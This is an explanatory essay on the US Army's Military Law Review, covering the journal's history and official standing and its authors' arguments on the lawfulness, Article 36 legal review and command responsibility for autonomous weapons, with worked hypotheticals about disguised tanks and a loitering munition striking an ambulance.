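# The Military Law Review on Autonomous Weapons

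## What is the Military Law Review, and what authority do its articles carry?

The *Military Law Review* is the law journal of the US Army's Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School in Charlottesville, Virginia. The school trains judge advocates, officers who serve as military lawyers, and has published the journal since September 1958. Its subjects range from courts-martial and government employment to the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. A few of its articles discuss autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without a further human decision. They cover whether such weapons can be lawful, how military lawyers should review them before troops use them, and who is responsible for an unlawful attack. None of these articles is legally binding, although an arm of the US Army publishes them.

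### Founding

In February 1955 the American Bar Association accredited the school, then the only military law school with that accreditation. In *The Military Law Review*, a history the journal printed for its own fiftieth anniversary, Borch (2008) links the journal's founding to the school's wish to keep its accreditation and raise the reputation of military legal education. The school was also seeking authority from Congress to grant degrees.

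The Army's school already had a department for research and publications. Since 1951 that department had sent judge advocates a Chronicle Letter, a practical digest of recent court rulings and of opinions by senior government lawyers. But reputable civilian law schools published scholarship in law reviews, and the Army's school had no equivalent. Officers in its Advanced Course, the forerunner of today's Graduate Course, had to write a thesis, and an editor could easily turn a good one into an article. Borch plausibly infers that accreditation, the theses and the publishing department together led to the journal. The memorandum that announced it on 30 April 1958 gave a simpler purpose, which was for active and reserve military lawyers to share their experience and research with fellow Army lawyers.

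The first issue, dated 15 September 1958, runs to 136 pages. It was officially Army pamphlet 27-100-1, but it had the size, format and citation style of a civilian law review. All three of its articles began as Advanced Course theses. Captain Cabell Cobbs and First Lieutenant Roberts Warren wrote on military searches and seizures, and Captain Dwan Kerig on the statutes governing service members, especially retirees, who take other government jobs. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Kovar covered non-appropriated fund activities, such as clubs and exchanges that the military runs without money from Congress. None of the articles concerned the conduct of war, but the journal had covered that subject by its fourth issue, the Department of the Army's *Military Law Review* (1959) for April. That issue opened with an article by Captain Gordon Baldwin on whether the traditional laws of war could help commanders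 keep a limited war limited.

### Authors and editors

The founders had Army lawyers in mind, but the circle of authors has since widened. By spring 1982 the Department of the Army's *Military Law Review* (1982) offered a forum to anyone with an interest in military law, and by 2017 it invited submissions from both military and civilian authors. The second issue of 2017, which includes Abdel-Monem (2017), *Privileged Communications of Military Chaplains and Mental Health Professionals*, illustrates the mix. Two majors and a second lieutenant wrote three of its six pieces, and writers without a military rank supplied the other three, one of them a lecture. The issue still included student work, as Major Cynthia Marshall submitted the lead article as part of a Master of Laws degree at the school.

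A Board of Editors at the school decides what to print. In 2017 its members included the school's dean, the heads of the Administrative and Civil Law Department, the director of the professional communications program and several editors. They judged submissions by their argument, research and style, and by their fit with the journal's mission of advancing the practice of law within the military. Ten years earlier the board's decisions needed the dean's final approval, according to the masthead of the Department of the Army's *The Army Lawyer* (2007). Reserve officers have also served as adjunct editors and earned points toward military retirement for time spent on submissions, according to a masthead of The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School's *Military Law Review*.

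The 2017 criteria do not mention outside peer review. This is normal for American law reviews, most of which let students select articles, but it makes the board's acceptance weaker evidence of an article's quality than acceptance by a refereed journal would be.

### Official standing

The preface to the April 1959 issue contained the disclaimer "At no time will this pamphlet purport to define Army policy." The 2017 editors likewise wrote that the journal does not issue official policy, that each author alone is responsible for an article's content, and that the opinions in it are not necessarily those of the government, the Defense Department, the Army or the school.

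A judge advocate who gives advice contrary to a *Review* article therefore breaks no rule. Doctrine, by contrast, consists of the official manuals, regulations and directives that tell US forces and their lawyers what the law requires and how to apply it. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, applies within the department whether or not scholars find it persuasive. Scholarship also ranks low in international law. States make the rules through treaties and through practice that they accept as law. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of leading scholars are only a subsidiary means of determining those rules. An article by a mid-career officer depends almost entirely on its reasoning to persuade.

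The journal is nonetheless closer to official thinking than a civilian law review, since many of its authors and readers advise commanders for a living. Its authors still examine official positions. Marshall's article concerned the Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, which sets out the department's legal views and rejected guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross on when civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection. Marshall concluded that the department's approach exposes civilians to attack for more kinds of activity, and for longer, than the guidance would.

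Officers at the military law schools may no longer be as free to choose their subjects. *Academic Freedom and U.S. JAG Schools* (2026), a post on the Global Military Justice Reform blog by the president of the National Institute of Military Justice, describes an officer at one of the schools who was pressured to drop a paper topic and learned that its viewpoint did not fit the preferences of the judge advocates' corps. The post names neither the officer nor the school, so it is weak evidence about the *Review* in particular. But the journal draws on student papers, so pressure on students could affect which papers reach its board.

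### Frequency and access

The journal became a quarterly in 1959 and nominally still is one. HeinOnline (2026), a subscription database of legal periodicals, lists it at four issues a year, with coverage from 1958 to 2026. Judging by its volume numbers, however, it appears to publish more slowly. Each quarterly issue used to form its own volume, so the count had reached 96 by spring 1982 and 197 by fall 2008. Later the editors began to put more than one issue into a volume. The second issue of 2017 belongs to volume 225, and Major Nicholas Mahanic's article on the legal review of space weapons appeared in volume 232 in 2026, according to a list of citations in Texas Tech Law Library's *April Faculty Publications*. If a full volume means four issues, an increase of seven volumes in nine years puts the journal behind schedule.

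Readers no longer need a paper copy of the journal. Michigan State University Libraries' catalog record, *Military law review*, dates the print version from 1958 to 2017 and links permanently to free online access. HeinOnline's *Military Legal Resources (U.S. Army JAG School)* also gives subscribers every issue, along with theses from the school's Master of Laws program. Most articles are government works without copyright. The *Foreword* to the 2008 anniversary volume reported 1,121,175 "hits" on the journal at a Library of Congress website in ten months, though hits count server requests rather than readers.

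### Journals with similar names

*The Army Lawyer* comes from the same school and is the periodical most easily confused with the *Review*. It dates from 1971 and serves legal practice more than scholarship. In March 2007 it was a monthly for the official use of Army lawyers, and that month's issue carried a main article, notes from the field, advice from trial judges, book reviews and news of training courses. The two periodicals have at times shared staff. In the early 1980s, captains who mainly edited *The Army Lawyer* also worked on the *Review*. By 2020, each had its own editor-in-chief, and *The Army Lawyer* was appearing six times a year (U.S. Army Judge Advocate General's Corps, *The Army Lawyer*, 2020).

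The *Review*'s online archive may now have gaps. According to a notice on the official page of *The Army Lawyer*, the Army has removed or is modifying certain articles and images to comply with Defense Department policy and recent executive orders. The notice does not mention the *Review*.

The other services have their own law reviews, and HeinOnline lists each at one issue a year. The Navy's began in 1947 as the *JAG Journal*, so it is older than the Army's. It is now the Naval Justice School's *Naval Law Review*, and its publisher attaches a similar disclaimer. The *Air Force Law Review* began in 1959 as a bulletin and took its current name in 1974.

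The *Military Law and the Law of War Review* belongs to the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War and has no connection with the US Army. It has a French title as well as an English one, and it covers a wider range of subjects than the *Military Law Review*. The contents listed in *New Issue* (2025) include an empirical study of environmental rules made by Colombian rebels and an article on disinformation and state sovereignty.

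### Four principles of the law of armed conflict

Arguments about autonomous weapons in the *Review* draw on four principles that Army lawyers learn early: military necessity, distinction, proportionality and the ban on unnecessary suffering. (The *Law of War Manual* has a slightly different list. It treats unnecessary suffering under the heading of humanity, and adds honor.)

Military necessity permits the measures that a force needs to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law of armed conflict forbids them. It does not excuse breaking a rule, because the states that wrote the rules had already taken military needs into account. Baldwin made much the same point in the 1959 Department of the Army issue, citing the preamble to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, whose drafters wished to reduce the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit." For example, a commander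 may destroy a bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross, but may not shoot prisoners to avoid the inconvenience of guarding them.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Lieutenant Colonel Mark Maxwell and Major Richard Meyer, writing in the 2007 Department of the Army periodical, called it "the cornerstone of the Law of War." The rule also protects soldiers, since a soldier who attacks only lawful targets is immune from prosecution for the results. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. This exception causes much of the difficulty in practice, because insurgents often wear no uniform and civilian contractors work close to the fighting.

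An autonomous weapon must handle the same confusion with sensors and software, or its operators must confine it to places where the confusion does not arise. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy lays tires on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognize them as military objectives. That error spares a lawful target, but mistaking a farm vehicle for a tank would endanger civilians.

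Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both quantities are forecasts, so a lawyer assesses the decision on the information available at the time, not on how many people died. There is no fixed formula for weighing one against the other. Destroying an apartment building to kill one sniper would be hard to defend, while the same damage might be lawful if the basement held the headquarters directing an enemy offensive. The comparison depends on the particular situation, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns whether a person can make that judgment before the weapon has found its target.

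The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants too. It rules out weapons whose design adds to injury without serving a military purpose, such as those that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A lawyer checks for this, among other things, in the legal review of a weapon before the armed forces field it. Autonomy itself has little bearing on the answer, because a bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. An autonomous gun with ordinary ammunition therefore raises problems mainly under the rules of distinction and proportionality.

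### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if an operator only has to activate it and it can then pick out targets and attack them by itself. A person still switches the weapon on, and usually decides where and when, but no longer chooses the particular target.

The US definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. A gun that follows fixed rules about speed and direction can meet it, but a machine-learning program that recommends targets to an officer does not, as long as the officer makes the choice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Badman and Rajan, 2025) covers only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, so its conclusions do not necessarily apply to everything in the US category.

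Lawyers and engineers also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, works this way when its crew picks a target and fires a missile at it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, can operate this way against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement once the weapon has been launched. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the transmitter it finds.

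These expressions are common usage and do not replace the directive's definition. Phalanx in its automatic mode and Harpy both meet that definition because the machine selects the target, even if a supervisor can stop the attack. The Reaper falls outside it because its crew chooses each target.

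## What have its authors argued about the lawfulness and legal review of autonomous weapons?

In a 2013 *Military Law Review* article, Allyson Hauptman, then a West Point cadet, asked whether a weapon that chooses its own targets can comply with the law of armed conflict. In a 2020 article in the same journal, Major Annemarie Vazquez argued that judge advocates should help design such weapons.

### Hauptman's argument

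Most international bans on weapons concern what a weapon does to people. Hauptman points out in *Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* that automation changes how a weapon achieves its effects, so the existing bans offer little guidance and autonomous weapons have to be judged by general principles.

The article appeared in volume 218 of the Military Law Review, which the legal database vLex dates to December 2013. By then some forty organizations had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and lobby groups were pressing the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. Hauptman doubted that a ban would solve every problem, because innovators seldom abandon an exciting technology and weapons that were at least mostly autonomous already existed.

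Hauptman concentrates on two of the four principles, distinction and proportionality, because these test the machine's abilities. For the foreseeable future, people would address the other two in advance, considering military necessity when they program a robot and decide when to deploy it, and unnecessary suffering when they choose its ammunition. Hauptman allows that machines might one day make these higher-level decisions too.

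The conclusion is that people must remain in the "kill chain" (the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it) until technology can mirror human decision-making, but that autonomous weapons that obey the law of armed conflict are possible.

Hauptman's reasoning about necessity can be extended to distinction, though the article's introduction does not go that far. If a person can settle necessity beforehand by choosing when to launch, they can sometimes settle distinction beforehand too. For example, a commander might release a submarine-hunting weapon in a stretch of sea where the only submarines are the enemy's. Anything the weapon finds there is a lawful target, even though the weapon exercises no humanlike judgment. The commander could not do the same in a city. How much judgment a machine needs therefore depends heavily on where people use it, and a general requirement to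 mirror human thinking is too strict for the open sea.

"Part of the kill chain" is also a loose standard. It arguably covers both a sailor who can stop an automatic gun and an officer who launches a weapon that nobody can recall. Commanders would need to know which of these roles meets the standard.

### The dispute over a ban

Human Rights Watch made the best-known case for a ban in *Losing Humanity*, published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, a year before Hauptman's article appeared. The group argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. It said they might also violate the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under principles of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. It also argued that such weapons would weaken safeguards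 outside the law, such as a soldier's compassion, and urged governments to prohibit them.

Hauptman shares some of this pessimism about machines acting alone. The two disagree about military necessity, which Hauptman assigns to the people who program and deploy the robot, and about whether the machine's shortcomings justify a permanent ban.

The fullest legal reply came from Schmitt (2013), a professor at the US Naval War College. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, he accused Human Rights Watch of blurring two bodies of rules. The first makes some weapons unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, which an army may not use even against enemy troops. The second governs how an army uses lawful weapons and forbids, for example, shooting a civilian with a rifle. On this view, evidence that an autonomous weapon would fail in a crowded town shows only that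 an army may not use it there. The same weapon might be lawful against armored vehicles in an empty desert, so lawyers have to judge each system separately.

Schmitt is right about the structure of the law, and his point refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon must be unlawful. It is a weaker argument against a treaty. Schmitt remarks that if the weapons could not meet legal standards, customary law would already forbid them, whatever a treaty provided. But a treaty can also forbid states to develop or stockpile a weapon and give them an agreed way to check on one another, which customary rules on attacks cannot do.

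Schmitt also objected that a ban was premature. He argued that no such weapons had "even left the drawing board", and that banning them on speculation would rule out any that might harm fewer civilians than existing arms. Hauptman thought such weapons already existed, but much of the disagreement is over definitions. Schmitt classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks a category of targets that a human operator has selected. Harpy, which its operators send to look for enemy radars, may be only semi-autonomous by that test, but it counts as autonomous under the Defense Department's definition, which Hauptman used.

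The two camps still disagree about definitions. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and hold them to a stricter standard than the principle of distinction requires. The complaint about the standard has merit, because the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and has never demanded that soldiers make no mistakes. But a soldier who misidentifies a vehicle makes one mistake, while a software fault can repeat it in every copy of a weapon before anyone notices.

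### How the technology has changed

Schmitt's remark about the drawing board is now out of date. Badman and Rajan reported in 2025 that armed forces were using AI in a growing number of deployed systems, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, and in software that helps with targeting in real time. Many of these are not autonomous weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, distinguishes systems that help people decide, for example by identifying and tracking possible targets, from systems that make a decision and carry it out. But the underlying technology is often similar, and an army may only need to remove the step where a person gives approval to turn the first kind into the second.

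In 2013 Schmitt also dismissed the fear that robots would "go rogue". He argued that an autonomous weapon might malfunction, but so might a catapult, or a missile that loses its guidance. He saw only one real risk, that an enemy or a hacker would tamper with the weapon. The comparison with a missile works less well for neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, because their developers cannot always explain why they act as they do. At the May 2025 symposium that produced the tires-on-tanks scenario, many of the scientists and engineers acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future systems would reach lethal decisions, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*.

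Some of the uncertainty comes from the training data. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a weapon that has to tell an enemy tank from a school bus. If engineers trained it on synthetic data, such as computer-generated images, it may perform somewhat differently on a real battlefield. A weapon that keeps learning after activation is even harder to predict because it may change its behavior without human input.

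These developments expose a weakness in Hauptman's requirement that a weapon mirror human decision-making. A modern system might identify vehicles as accurately as a trained observer without working anything like a human mind, and the requirement, read literally, would rule it out however well it performed. Reliable performance in the conditions where troops will use the weapon is a better test, and engineers can measure it. This test would not end the wider debate, because *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, lists gaps in accountability and moral objections to machines taking human lives among the main issues. But it would replace a general argument about robots with a question about a particular weapon and its test results, which a legal weapons review is supposed to answer.

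### Is there a duty to review weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the clearest duty to review new weapons. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The wording fits Schmitt's two bodies of rules. A state must not field a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, but it can field one with restrictions if its use would be unlawful only in some.

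The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it only if the provision has become customary law. Buchan finds the evidence mixed. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. Among states that have not joined, only Israel and the United States are known to do so. The US government describes its reviews as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law.

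Buchan derives a narrower duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which does bind the United States. States must respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it, and Buchan argues that they cannot do so without checking a weapon before troops receive it. Article 36, by contrast, applies from the first studies of a weapon onward and requires the reviewer to consider every relevant rule of international law, including those outside the law of armed conflict. If Buchan is right, the United States has considerable freedom to redesign its review procedure but could not lawfully abolish it.

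### How the Army reviews a weapon

Three U.S. Defense Department directives govern the legal review of autonomous weapons. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires an authorized attorney to conduct the review, and Directive 3000.09 applies these requirements to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Legal review of weapons is much older than current AI. In a reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the department cited a 2003 version of the attorney rule and a 1979 Army regulation on weapons reviews.

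Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), sets out the U.S. Army's current procedure. When the Army intends to acquire a weapon, including a cyber weapon, the proposal goes to the National Security Law Division in the office of The Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior uniformed lawyer. The division conducts the review on that officer's behalf, although The Judge Advocate General may assign particular systems to another office. The Army needs the review before it fields the weapon.

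The reviewing lawyer then works through three questions from the *Law of War Manual*, which McKee and Colclough list in their Lieber Institute post:

- Does the design of the weapon cause unnecessary suffering? The answer depends mostly on the warhead or ammunition.
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? A weapon is, broadly, if its users cannot direct it at a military objective. For an autonomous weapon, the lawyer needs evidence of how reliably the sensors and software recognize their targets.
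- Does the weapon fall into a prohibited category, such as biological weapons? No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so autonomy alone does not put a weapon in this group.

Even if a weapon passes, the lawyer examines how the Army plans to use it and can recommend restrictions, special training or rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force). Much of what worried Hauptman belongs to this part of the review. Proportionality is not among the three questions because it depends on the particular attack. For example, a reviewer can approve a weapon for use against ships on the open sea and leave its use in a harbor to a separate decision.

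Legal review was developed for weapons that stayed the same after delivery. Reviewers traditionally looked at the hardware's performance limits and at largely fixed software, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, and weapons that learn require far more testing. Buchan explains that a lawyer reviewing such a weapon need not be an engineer but must be able to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean, which usually involves working closely with technical experts and sometimes with the manufacturer. Even then, when nobody can fully explain a system's behavior, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

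### Vazquez and the design of weapons

Vazquez's article, "LAWS and Lawyers" (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), proposes that judge advocates take part in the design work. This makes particular sense for AI, because by the time a finished weapon reaches the National Security Law Division, its engineers have already chosen the training images, set how confident the software must be before it attacks, and decided what happens if the weapon loses contact with its operator. A lawyer who first sees the weapon at that point can reject it or restrict its use, but changing it is expensive.

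A lawyer could help with each of the four activities listed in Article 36. While the Army is studying an idea, a judge advocate could ask what the weapon will attack and which civilians are likely to be nearby. During development, the lawyer could press for training images that include tractors, buses and other vehicles the software might confuse with tanks, and could help engineers turn a legal rule into something they can test. When the Army negotiates to acquire the system, it could insist on access to the test data and the right to examine later updates. When the Army adopts the system, the lawyer could write the remaining limits into training and rules of engagement.

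US policy already includes some design rules with a legal purpose. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Schmitt quotes, requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's state, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These features are much easier to build in from the start than to add later.

A lawyer who gets involved early and spends years helping to shape a weapon may be slow to conclude that it is unlawful. The Army could reduce that risk by giving the final review to someone who had no part in the design.

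### Tanks disguised with tires

Software also changes after a weapon enters service, so even a lawyer who was present throughout its design may need to review the weapon again. In the 2025 symposium scenario, for example, tires on enemy tanks defeat the weapon's sensors, and engineers respond with a software update, perhaps by retraining the system on pictures of tanks covered in tires. The enemy will soon try something else, so the Army may want each new version within hours.

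Under the Army's rules, as McKee and Colclough describe them, the original legal opinion lapses when soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The National Security Law Division must then conduct a new review. The update doesn't change the warhead or the intended use, since the weapon still targets tanks. On this reading, the engineers have only restored an ability the weapon had when lawyers approved it.

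A software update can change a weapon's anticipated effects even when the explosive stays the same. Software trained to recognize a tank beneath a pile of tires may also mistake a truck carrying scrap rubber for a tank. Suppose the old version mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and the new one mistakes five in 1,000. If the weapon scans 2,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistakes rises from two to ten. It would be strange to call that fivefold increase in the danger to civilians an insubstantial change in effects.

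McKee and Colclough do not say when retraining calls for another legal review and ask the Army to decide. The most sensible reading of the present rule is that the answer depends on test results. If the retrained version recognizes disguised tanks and makes no more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the old one, the original legal opinion should stand. If the mistakes increase noticeably, or if nobody has measured them, the weapon should be reviewed again. But Directive 2311.01 covers every "modified" weapon, and a literal reading could extend it to the smallest software patch.

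A weapon that keeps learning in the field poses a further problem because there may be no identifiable moment when anyone modifies it. Its original review would have to specify how far its behavior can change before troops must stop using it.

### Moving reviews closer to the front

McKee and Colclough think the existing review system is too slow for a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side quickly counters the other's inventions and soldiers near the front can now reprogram weapons themselves. They write that sending every substantial change to one office creates "a single point of failure".

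They offer several remedies. Legal advisers in the units could write preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as a weapon matures. For instance, a brigade's judge advocate might draft a review while the unit is experimenting with a weapon, and leave the final review to the National Security Law Division once the Army acquires it. The Army could give lower levels more authority to approve weapons during named combat operations. It could also let commanders and lawyers responsible for a whole theater of war handle certain categories of review. A streamlined board within the division could fast-track urgent cases and use AI to help screen and rank them.

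International law allows much of this. According to Buchan, Article 36 does not require a standing committee, and even a battlefield commander can conduct a review, probably with a legal adviser. The main loss would be expertise. Buchan warns that commanders and their advisers may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or be unable to reach people who have it. Two brigades could also reach different conclusions about the same update. A brigade lawyer works beside the commander who wants the weapon, and may find it harder to refuse than an official in Washington would.

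One variant in McKee and Colclough's post avoids much of this by having the central office review the base system and lawyers in the theater check later modifications. For the disguised tanks, the division could approve the weapon along with a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles and a standard set of test images. Lawyers in the theater could then clear updates that stayed within the limit and send back the rest. The arrangement would still need engineers close enough to the fighting to run the tests, and images of the vehicles civilians there drive.

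## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon carries out an unlawful attack?

A weapon that passes its legal review can still kill the wrong people. *Command Responsibility for War Crimes* (Parks, 1973), the journal's best-known work on responsibility for unlawful killing in war, asks when a commander is criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates. It considers only human subordinates. Later writers extended the doctrine of command responsibility to machines, but it fits them poorly.

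### Parks and the trials after the Second World War

Major W. Hays Parks was a Marine Corps officer who taught at the Army's school. His article, which began as an Advanced Course thesis, opens volume 62 (fall 1973). The My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers in March 1968, prompted the article. Telford Taylor, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, had suggested that American leaders might hang if courts judged them by the standard applied to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Parks set out to establish what that standard had been.

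Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. In two weeks of February 1945, troops under his command killed more than 8,000 civilians in Manila. He said that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them, because the American advance had disrupted his communications and taken up all his attention. A US military commission with no lawyer among its members convicted him. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and he was hanged in 1946. The Court held that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops, but it did not settle what he must have known about their crimes to be held responsible for them.

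In *World War II Trials*, the second part of the article, Parks argues that there was evidence Yamashita knew of the atrocities. He points to the number of atrocities and victims, their spread across the islands, the similar methods and the officers who supervised many of the killings. He disagreed with the many readers who took Yamashita's case to mean that a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes whether or not he knew of them.

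Later tribunals were more precise. At Nuremberg, the judges in the High Command case said that convicting a commander required personal neglect amounting to a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what his subordinates were doing. The judges in the Hostage case held that a general could not plead ignorance of reports sent to his own headquarters. The Tokyo tribunal expected those responsible for prisoners to set up a system to protect them and check that it worked. Another tribunal acquitted Admiral Soemu Toyoda in 1949, after asking whether he knew of the atrocities or would have learned of them through "ordinary diligence".

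From these cases Parks draws a test in *The Standard Defined*, the article's third part. A commander may be liable if any of the following is true:

- The commander knows of an offense and fails to punish it or to take reasonable steps against a repetition.
- The commander fails to use the available means of finding out, should have known, and is criminally derelict in not knowing.
- The evidence is strong enough for a court to conclude that the commander must have known.

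Parks thought that commands differ too much for a single "reasonable commander" standard. He listed twelve factors for a court to weigh instead, including the commander's experience, staff and communications, the training of the troops, and the pace of the fighting. The scale of the crime also matters. A division commander might not hear that a patrol murdered one villager, but if the patrol killed fifty, a court can reasonably presume that the commander heard about it.

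Parks read "should have known" to mean that a commander becomes a party to subordinates' crimes only through wanton negligence, a heedless disregard of probable consequences. Simple negligence could still be dereliction of duty, which then carried at most three months' confinement. His example is a company commander in Vietnam who neither investigated nor reported the shooting of a prisoner within sixty feet of his position. A court-martial convicted the officer of dereliction and of disobeying a general order, and Parks doubted that a war crimes charge would have succeeded. The phrase "ordinary diligence" in the Toyoda judgment suggests a lower standard, so the old cases are not entirely consistent. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because their failures are more likely to involve carelessness than malice.

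### When the subordinate is a machine

In Parks's summary, a person is responsible for another's act only if there is "some sharing of the mens rea", the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. A weapon has no state of mind, so a person cannot share one with it.

*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) examines the modern doctrine of command responsibility element by element. A prosecutor must prove that a crime was committed, that the accused was the superior of the people who committed it, and that the accused knew or should have known of it (courts word this differently) and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

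The relationship between superior and subordinate depends on "effective control", the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias, whose argument Spadaro disputes, think a commander has such control over an autonomous weapon because the commander can withdraw it or limit where and when it operates. But commanders make the same decisions about artillery, which isn't considered a subordinate.

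They also argue that the weapon need only commit the forbidden act, such as attacking civilians, and need not intend it. On some accounts, a commander can be liable for the act of a soldier who has a personal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so they argue that the same should hold for the act of a machine. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form a criminal intent. Her position is more convincing. If a commander launches a weapon knowing that it is likely to hit civilians, the launch itself is the wrong, and a prosecutor gains little by treating the weapon as a soldier whom the commander failed to supervise.

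The knowledge requirement is easier to apply to machines. Among Parks's factors, a weapon's test record could replace the troops' training, and its data link could replace their communications. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that audit trails can sharpen accountability by supplying the evidence needed to hold a commander responsible. A log may record what the weapon attacked but not why, though it can still warn the commander. Because copies of a weapon can share a software fault, a single report could put a commander on notice about all of them.

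An autonomous weapon cannot be punished. A commander can ground it or have engineers reprogram it, but these are ways to prevent another unlawful attack.

In a 2021 article for the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, Major Matthew Miller, an Army judge advocate, used the doctrine of command responsibility differently, to work out how much human control the design and use of these weapons should preserve. He concluded that this approach could answer the worry about accountability. The *Military Law Review*'s connection to this debate is less direct. Spadaro argues that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians implies that soldiers and commanders must understand their weapons. She cites a 2015 article in the *Review* by Geoffrey Corn and James Schoettler, on precautions in attack, for that duty.

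### A loitering munition destroys an ambulance

Suppose an Army captain sets a loitering munition, a circling weapon like Harpy, to attack armored personnel carriers and launches it over the edge of a town. Twenty minutes later it destroys a clearly marked ambulance and kills two medics and their patient. The law protected the ambulance because it was doing medical work. Nobody in the captain's unit wanted it hit.

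The captain's own liability depends on what the captain knew at launch. If the captain knew from test reports that the software often confused ambulances with personnel carriers, and still sent the weapon over a street full of ambulances, the launch was reckless. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) accepts that a person could face prosecution for recklessly deploying, in a city, a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. A conviction would be harder to get at the International Criminal Court, where the usual standard is intent and knowledge. Its appeals judges have read knowledge of a future event to mean virtual certainty, and a one-in-ten chance of hitting an ambulance would fall far short of that. Additional Protocol I refers to "wilful" attacks on civilians, which the Red Cross commentary interprets to include reckless ones.

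The United States has joined neither the protocol nor the court. It normally charges its personnel under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The Code treats a killing by culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter, so a prosecutor could have a case even if the captain never meant to harm a civilian. But if the weapon had performed well in realistic tests that included ambulances, and this was its first such failure, the captain has probably committed no crime.

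Command responsibility applies to the captain's battalion commander. If the launch was a crime, and the battalion commander knew or should have known of it and did nothing, the doctrine applies as it did to Parks's generals. If the captain committed no crime, the battalion commander has none to answer for. Spadaro points out that after the first ambulance is destroyed, superior and operator are both on notice, and the superior may have to take the system out of use until engineers have corrected it. If the captain's report sat unread at battalion headquarters and the same model destroyed a second ambulance the next day, the judges in the Hostage case would probably have rejected a plea of ignorance.

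The developers are further from the attack. They may have trained the software on too few pictures of ambulances. To convict one of them of a war crime, a prosecutor would need to prove a causal link between that choice and the deaths, a connection with the armed conflict (which may have begun years after the engineer finished the work), and a criminal state of mind. An engineer who deliberately programmed the weapon to strike ambulances could be convicted, but one who was merely careless almost certainly could not. An engineer who hid bad test results falls somewhere between the two. Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, warns of the opposite error, in which courts blame whoever was closest to the attack. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and the captain could end up in the same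 position.

The victims' families might sue the manufacturer or the government instead. But Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute post *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes that state immunity often blocks such claims, and families may not be able to get classified details of the weapon's design and training data.

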